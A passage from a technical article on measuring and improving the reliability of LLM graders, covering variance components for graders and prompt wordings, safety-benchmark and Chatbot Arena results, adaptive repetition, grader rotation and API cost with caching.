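The response-by-wording variance measures how much the responses' relative scores change from one wording to another, and the response-by-grader variance does the same for graders. The three-way variance measures changes that occur only with particular combinations of grader and wording. The formula leaves out overall differences in severity, which matter for a pass mark but not for a ranking.

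Kishore's example has 120 requests in which language learners ask a professor for more time. Three graders score each request from 0 to 5, five times with each of four wordings, for a total of 7,200 scores. Kishore chose the variances and simulated all the data from them, so the data illustrate the method but are not evidence about real graders.

The estimated response variance is 1.089. The response-by-grader variance is 0.154, the call noise 0.108, the three-way variance 0.072 and the response-by-wording variance 0.052. Four wordings with one grader therefore have a relative error of

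> 0.052/4 + 0.154 + 0.072/4 + 0.108/4 = 0.212

and a reliability of 1.089/1.301, or 0.84. The table compares this with other designs. The row in which each grader gets its own wording is an addition, calculated from the same variances.

| Design | Calls per response | Predicted reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, one grader | 1 | 0.74 |
| One wording, one grader, five repeats | 5 | 0.78 |
| Four wordings, one grader | 4 | 0.84 |
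| One wording, three graders | 3 | 0.87 |
| Two wordings, each with two graders | 4 | 0.88 |
| Three graders, each with its own wording | 3 | 0.89 |
| Four wordings, each with three graders | 12 | 0.93 |
| The same, five repeats | 60 | 0.94 |

Repeats help least because they reduce only the call noise. Giving each grader its own wording works slightly better with three calls than the two-by-two design with four, since every call uses both a new wording and a new grader. In the pilot, the developer needs to cross every wording with every grader to tell the sources of noise apart, but afterwards this design uses more calls than necessary.

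A check based only on repeats would have missed most of the error. For each combination of grader and wording, the five repeated scores agreed closely, with a median Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement measure with a maximum of 1) of 0.93. But the reliability of a single call is only 0.74, or 0.67 if differences in severity count as errors.

The predictions depend on the quality of the pilot. With three graders, the 95% interval for the variance in their severity runs from 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore recommends using six to ten checked paraphrases, which are easy to add, and making a narrower claim when few graders are available.

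### A length bonus that reliability figures miss

Kishore's simulation also includes the length bonus mentioned earlier, which all the graders give but the simulated human raters do not. The average over four wordings and three graders still passes the usual checks. Its reliability is 0.93, its correlation with the average human score is 0.88, and its mean is almost identical to the human mean.

The bias appears only when one subtracts the human score from the graders' score and compares the difference with length. Each additional 9.5 words (one standard deviation) adds 0.23 points, so a request 19 words longer gains almost half a point. To find this bias, the developer needs some human scores and has to suspect length already, because the comparison tests one feature at a time.

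### Graders and wordings on a safety benchmark

Messing applied the same approach to real verdicts on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, which also funded the study. Three graders judged whether 141 responses from four models were safe, using five wordings and eight repeats. About 94% of the responses were clearly safe, and the verdicts differed on the remaining borderline cases.

| Source | Share of the variance of the benchmark's average score |
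|---|---|
| Choice of grader | 43.8% |
| Differences between items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item-by-grader disagreement | 16.7% |
| Wording-by-grader disagreement | 12.4% |
| Wording alone | under 0.5% |

The three sources that involve graders make up 73% of the variance. When Messing left out one grader at a time, their share stayed between 68% and 83%, so no single grader explains the large share.

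Wording can still matter to a developer with one grader, despite the tiny share for wording alone, because that share measures only shifts common to all graders. If a wording makes one grader stricter and another more lenient, the effect counts as wording-by-grader disagreement. The shares also appear to describe the full design, where averaging over 15 combinations of wording and grader has already shrunk this disagreement. Reversing the averaging suggests that the disagreement would cause over 40% of the variance with a single wording and a single grader.

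Messing predicted how much other designs would reduce the standard error, which is the typical error in the average score due to these sources. The table adds rough estimates for two three-call designs, calculated by reversing the averaging in the same way. This calculation also gives a result close to the published 49%.

| Design | Cost, one call per item = 1 | Reduction in standard error |
|---|---|---|
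| Three wordings, one grader | 3 | about 20% (estimate) |
| One wording, three graders | 3 | about 40% (estimate) |
| Three wordings, three graders | 9 | 49% |
| Five wordings, three graders, eight repeats | 120 | a further 5% |

Using three graders with one wording apparently gives most of the benefit of the nine-call design for a third of the cost, assuming all graders cost the same per call. The standard error doesn't show which grader is right about the borderline cases.

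### Agreement with human votes

On Chatbot Arena, people chat with two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Messing had three graders judge 4,676 of these comparisons under five wordings, once by scoring from 1 to 5 and once by picking a winner. The table shows how often the result matched the individual human vote when both named a winner.

| Format | One grader, one wording | Average over three graders and five wordings |
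|---|---|---|
| Scores from 1 to 5 | 67.0% | 72.5% |
| Pairwise choice | 68.3% | 69.6% |

Averaging improved agreement by 5.5 points for scores but only 1.3 for pairwise choices. The single and averaged versions named a winner on the same number of comparisons, so the gain for scores doesn't come simply from breaking more ties. Averaged scores may do better because they preserve how strongly each grader preferred an answer. For pairwise choices, 1.3 points is a small gain for 15 times as many calls. Individual voters disagree with one another, which limits how high agreement can go.

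The agreement figures don't separate the effect of more graders from that of more wordings, but a different test does. Messing estimated how much a developer could gain by submitting 27 versions of a model and publishing only the best result. With one grader and one wording, the expected gain was 56 points on the Elo scale used for the Arena ranking. Using either five wordings or three graders reduced it to 46 points, and using both reduced it to 32. Five wordings therefore helped as much as three graders in this test, but needed five calls instead of three.

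More comparisons with the same grader and wording don't solve the problem. In simulations with 2,000 comparisons in total, the usual 95% confidence interval contained the average over all graders and wordings only 78% of the time, though its coverage was reasonable with 100 comparisons. Adding data narrows the interval around the result for one particular setup, not around that average.

### Why another experiment favoured wordings

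Subasic and colleagues found that combining verdicts from several wordings was more reliable than combining verdicts from different graders or varying both. This seems to contradict the AILuminate result, although Subasic and colleagues also identify the choice of grader as the largest source of disagreement. Both findings can be true if the studies count different things as errors.

The reliabilities in the earlier table concern how any suitable grader would score the responses, so a grader's personal ranking counts as error. A developer who wants only the average verdict of one chosen grader can count that ranking as part of the result. Kishore's same simulated variances then give different reliabilities.

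| Design | Reliability for any suitable grader | Reliability for the chosen grader |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Five repeats | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Four wordings | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Averaging over four wordings leaves little error for the chosen grader, and adding a second grader would change what the average measures. If Subasic and colleagues' comparison scores methods higher when their verdicts stay the same, it will tend to favour adding wordings over adding graders, because five graders can disagree for more reasons than one grader given five wordings.

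The studies also differ in their unit of analysis. Messing's shares refer to an average over 141 items, and averaging largely cancels changes in individual verdicts but not a grader's general strictness. By Messing's formula, item-by-grader disagreement has about 50 times the variance of differences in strictness before averaging over items. Subasic and colleagues examined agreement on individual items, where rewording the prompt can change many verdicts without changing the overall average.

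The tasks and graders also differ. Graders may apply different standards for what counts as an unsafe answer, and rewording the prompt won't remove those differences. Checking an answer against a reference leaves less room for them. The five graders in the paraphrasing study also varied in ability, so an average over graders could include some that were clearly worse than the best.

Finally, the result depends on which wordings the researchers include. In a test on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with an answer key, Messing attributed 2.7% of the variance to wording. That figure excludes a fifth wording that did not ask for a letter, which caused many answers to be cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised wording's share to 70%.

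Neither study shows which option will work better for a new task. If the aim is to match human judgment, a developer can find out by running a pilot with two or three graders, a few wordings and some human labels. If one grader is clearly the most accurate in the pilot, averaging its verdicts with those of the others could reduce accuracy.

### Stopping early and moving calls to uncertain items

Many items don't need the full number of calls. In *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) first run each comparison once in each order and stop if the model picks the same winner both times. Otherwise, they repeat both orders until one answer has more votes, up to a limit of 24 calls.

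The method relies on a pattern found in three unnamed graders. On at least 93.7% of pairs in every test, one of the two orders produced the same verdict in all 12 calls. One would expect this when position bias and the grader's real preference favour the same answer. In the other order they favour different answers, and the verdict may vary. If a grader always picks answer X when X comes first and occasionally picks it when X comes second, the first time it picks X in second position breaks the tie in favour of X.

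Early stopping matched the accuracy of 24 calls while using 81% fewer. Few developers would make 24 calls, so the practical saving is smaller. Early stopping was more accurate than a simple two-call swap but used 4.6 calls on average, and 9.4 for one grader with a strong bias towards the first answer. It also relies on call noise to break ties, so a grader that gives the same conflicting verdicts every time will use all 24 calls and still end in a tie. At temperature 0, new wordings would therefore be a better way to break ties.

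A second version asks the grader how confident it is and uses the answer to give up sooner on hopeless ties. Vardasbi and colleagues report 87% fewer calls than the full 24, or about three per pair. They say that this includes 24 calls for each pair in the tenth of the data used to calibrate the method. But even if every other pair needed only two calls, the average would be

> 0.1 × 24 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.2

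Five of the six reported averages are lower than this, so those five can't include the calibration as described. The confidence-based version is probably worth using only when the developer can calibrate it on a small part of a large dataset.

In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) give more calls to items whose scores vary more. Each new call goes to the item with the largest ratio of estimated variance to calls already made for that item. They tested this on 1,000 responses by drawing from 30 stored scores for each. With 50,000 draws, the largest error among the 1,000 average scores was about the same as with 100,000 draws split evenly.

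Compared with an even split, dividing calls among items in proportion to their variances lowers the variance of the worst item's average score but not the mean variance across items. Suppose two items have variances of 1 and 0.25 per call, and the developer has ten calls. An even split gives the average scores variances of 0.2 and 0.05, while an eight-to-two split, in proportion to the variances, gives both 0.125. The mean variance is 0.125 either way, and the two splits give equal means for any number of items. A developer who cares about the typical item should divide the calls in proportion to the standard deviations, which here means about 6.7 and 3.3 calls and a mean variance of 0.1125.

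The method also needs many calls per item. Saha and colleagues used the first 20 calls on each item to estimate the variances, which is more than most developers would use on an item in total. They repeated a single prompt, so the method would assign few calls to items that the grader consistently gets wrong, or on which its verdict changes only with the wording.

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) report that variation between repeats is a weak guide to which verdicts are wrong. They used GPT-5.4 mini to pick the best of four answers and sent the uncertain cases to the larger GPT-5.4. A wrong case had higher variance than a right one only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Sending some cases to the larger model was no more cost-effective than calling the small one eight times on every case.

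Scoring each answer eight times instead of once raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%, with most of the gain from the first three scores. But Lail and Markham counted every tie as an error, and ties fell from 20.4% to 4.5%. If each tie was between the right answer and one other, breaking ties at random would give 81.9% for one score and 83.8% for eight, a gain of only about 2 points. Adding one sentence to the prompt on what matters for the type of question, such as valid reasoning in mathematics, improved accuracy by 3 points with a single score. That sentence changes the grading standard rather than paraphrasing the prompt, but it costs almost nothing, so it makes sense to improve the prompt before paying for repeats.

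### Rotating graders across items

When only the average over many items matters, a developer can use several graders without making extra calls. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) has the graders take turns. With five graders, the first judges items 1, 6, 11 and so on, and the second judges items 2, 7, 12 and so on. Each grader judges the same number of items, so their differences in average strictness cancel in the total. If the developer instead picks a grader at random for each item, some graders get more items by chance, and the differences don't fully cancel.

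The test used MT-Bench, with five models serving as both the graders and the models being graded. Graders' preferences could be extreme. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B gave itself a score that tied for first place, while the five graders together ranked it last. The table shows how often each way of dividing five calls per question put the wrong model first. The right model is the one that ranks first when all graders and all available answers are used.

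| Five calls per question | Wrong model in first place |
|---|---|
| One grader judges five answers | 51% |
| A random grader for each of five answers | 33% |
| All five graders judge one answer | 27% |
| Five graders take turns over five answers | 20% |

Having the five graders take turns works better than having them all judge one answer because it also averages over five different answers from the tested model. "Wrong" here means different from the panel's ranking, and Zhu and colleagues point out that a bias shared by the whole panel would remain. On MindEval, a mental health benchmark, all three methods with several graders put the right model first in every trial, while a single grader failed to do so in 20% of trials.

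Rotation also works for wordings, and a developer can rotate graders and wordings at the same time. This fits Messing's result on MMLU, where asking 200 questions under different wordings was better than repeating them with the same wording. At equal cost, three repeats per question led to 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a planned allocation, which used new questions first and added wordings once the questions ran out. However, rotation doesn't help when a verdict decides what happens to a single answer, because each verdict still depends just as much on its grader.

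### The cost of grading a training run

Suppose a training run produces eight answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or 80,000 answers to grade. Each grading call has 2,000 input tokens: 300 for the rubric, 100 for the instructions that the developer rewords, and 1,600 for the question and answer. The grader writes 200 tokens. Lail and Markham listed these prices per million input and output tokens in April 2026: $0.75 and $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini, $1 and $5 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and $2.50 and $15 for GPT-5.4. Prices change quickly, so a new estimate would need current ones.

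| Grading of each answer | Verdicts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, once | 1 | $192 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, three repeats in one request | 3 | $336 |
| GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each with its own wording | 2 | $432 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, three wordings | 3 | $576 |
| GPT-5.4, once | 1 | $640 |
| GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each with two wordings | 4 | $864 |

Three repeats are cheaper than three wordings because a developer can request several outputs for one prompt and pay for the input only once. Three wordings require three prompts, each containing the answer to be graded.

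Caching, which discounts repeated prompt beginnings, can remove most of this disadvantage. The discount ends at the first difference from the stored text, even if everything after it is identical. If the reworded instructions come first, the three prompts for an answer differ from the start and can't share the 1,600 tokens that follow. If the instructions come last, the second and third prompts can reuse both the rubric and the answer.

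The next table assumes that cached input costs a tenth of the normal price and that the provider caches text of any length.

| Three wordings on GPT-5.4 mini | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No caching | $576 |
| Reworded instructions, rubric, answer | $511 |
| Rubric, answer, reworded instructions | $355 |

With the best layout, three wordings cost little more than three repeats. The savings depend on the provider's discount, its minimum length for cached text, how long it keeps that text, and any storage fee. The developer should also wait until the first prompt is in the cache before sending the other two, because the provider may charge full price for all three if they are sent at once.

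The same rule applies to other variations. Shuffled score levels should come after the answer, or each new order will end the discount early. Swapping two answers changes the text from the first answer onwards, so only the text before that answer can stay in the cache. Different graders can't share cached text at all, which lowers the cost of extra wordings on one grader relative to extra graders. Moving the instructions can change the verdicts, as Zarei and colleagues found when they moved the source article, so a developer should settle the layout before the pilot.

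In this example, the developer should use the same graders and wordings for all eight answers to a prompt, so that differences in strictness cancel if the training method compares the answers with one another. If the developer rotated graders among the eight answers, one could score highest just because its grader was lenient. Rotating graders from prompt to prompt avoids this and still exposes the model to several graders during training, with only one call per answer.
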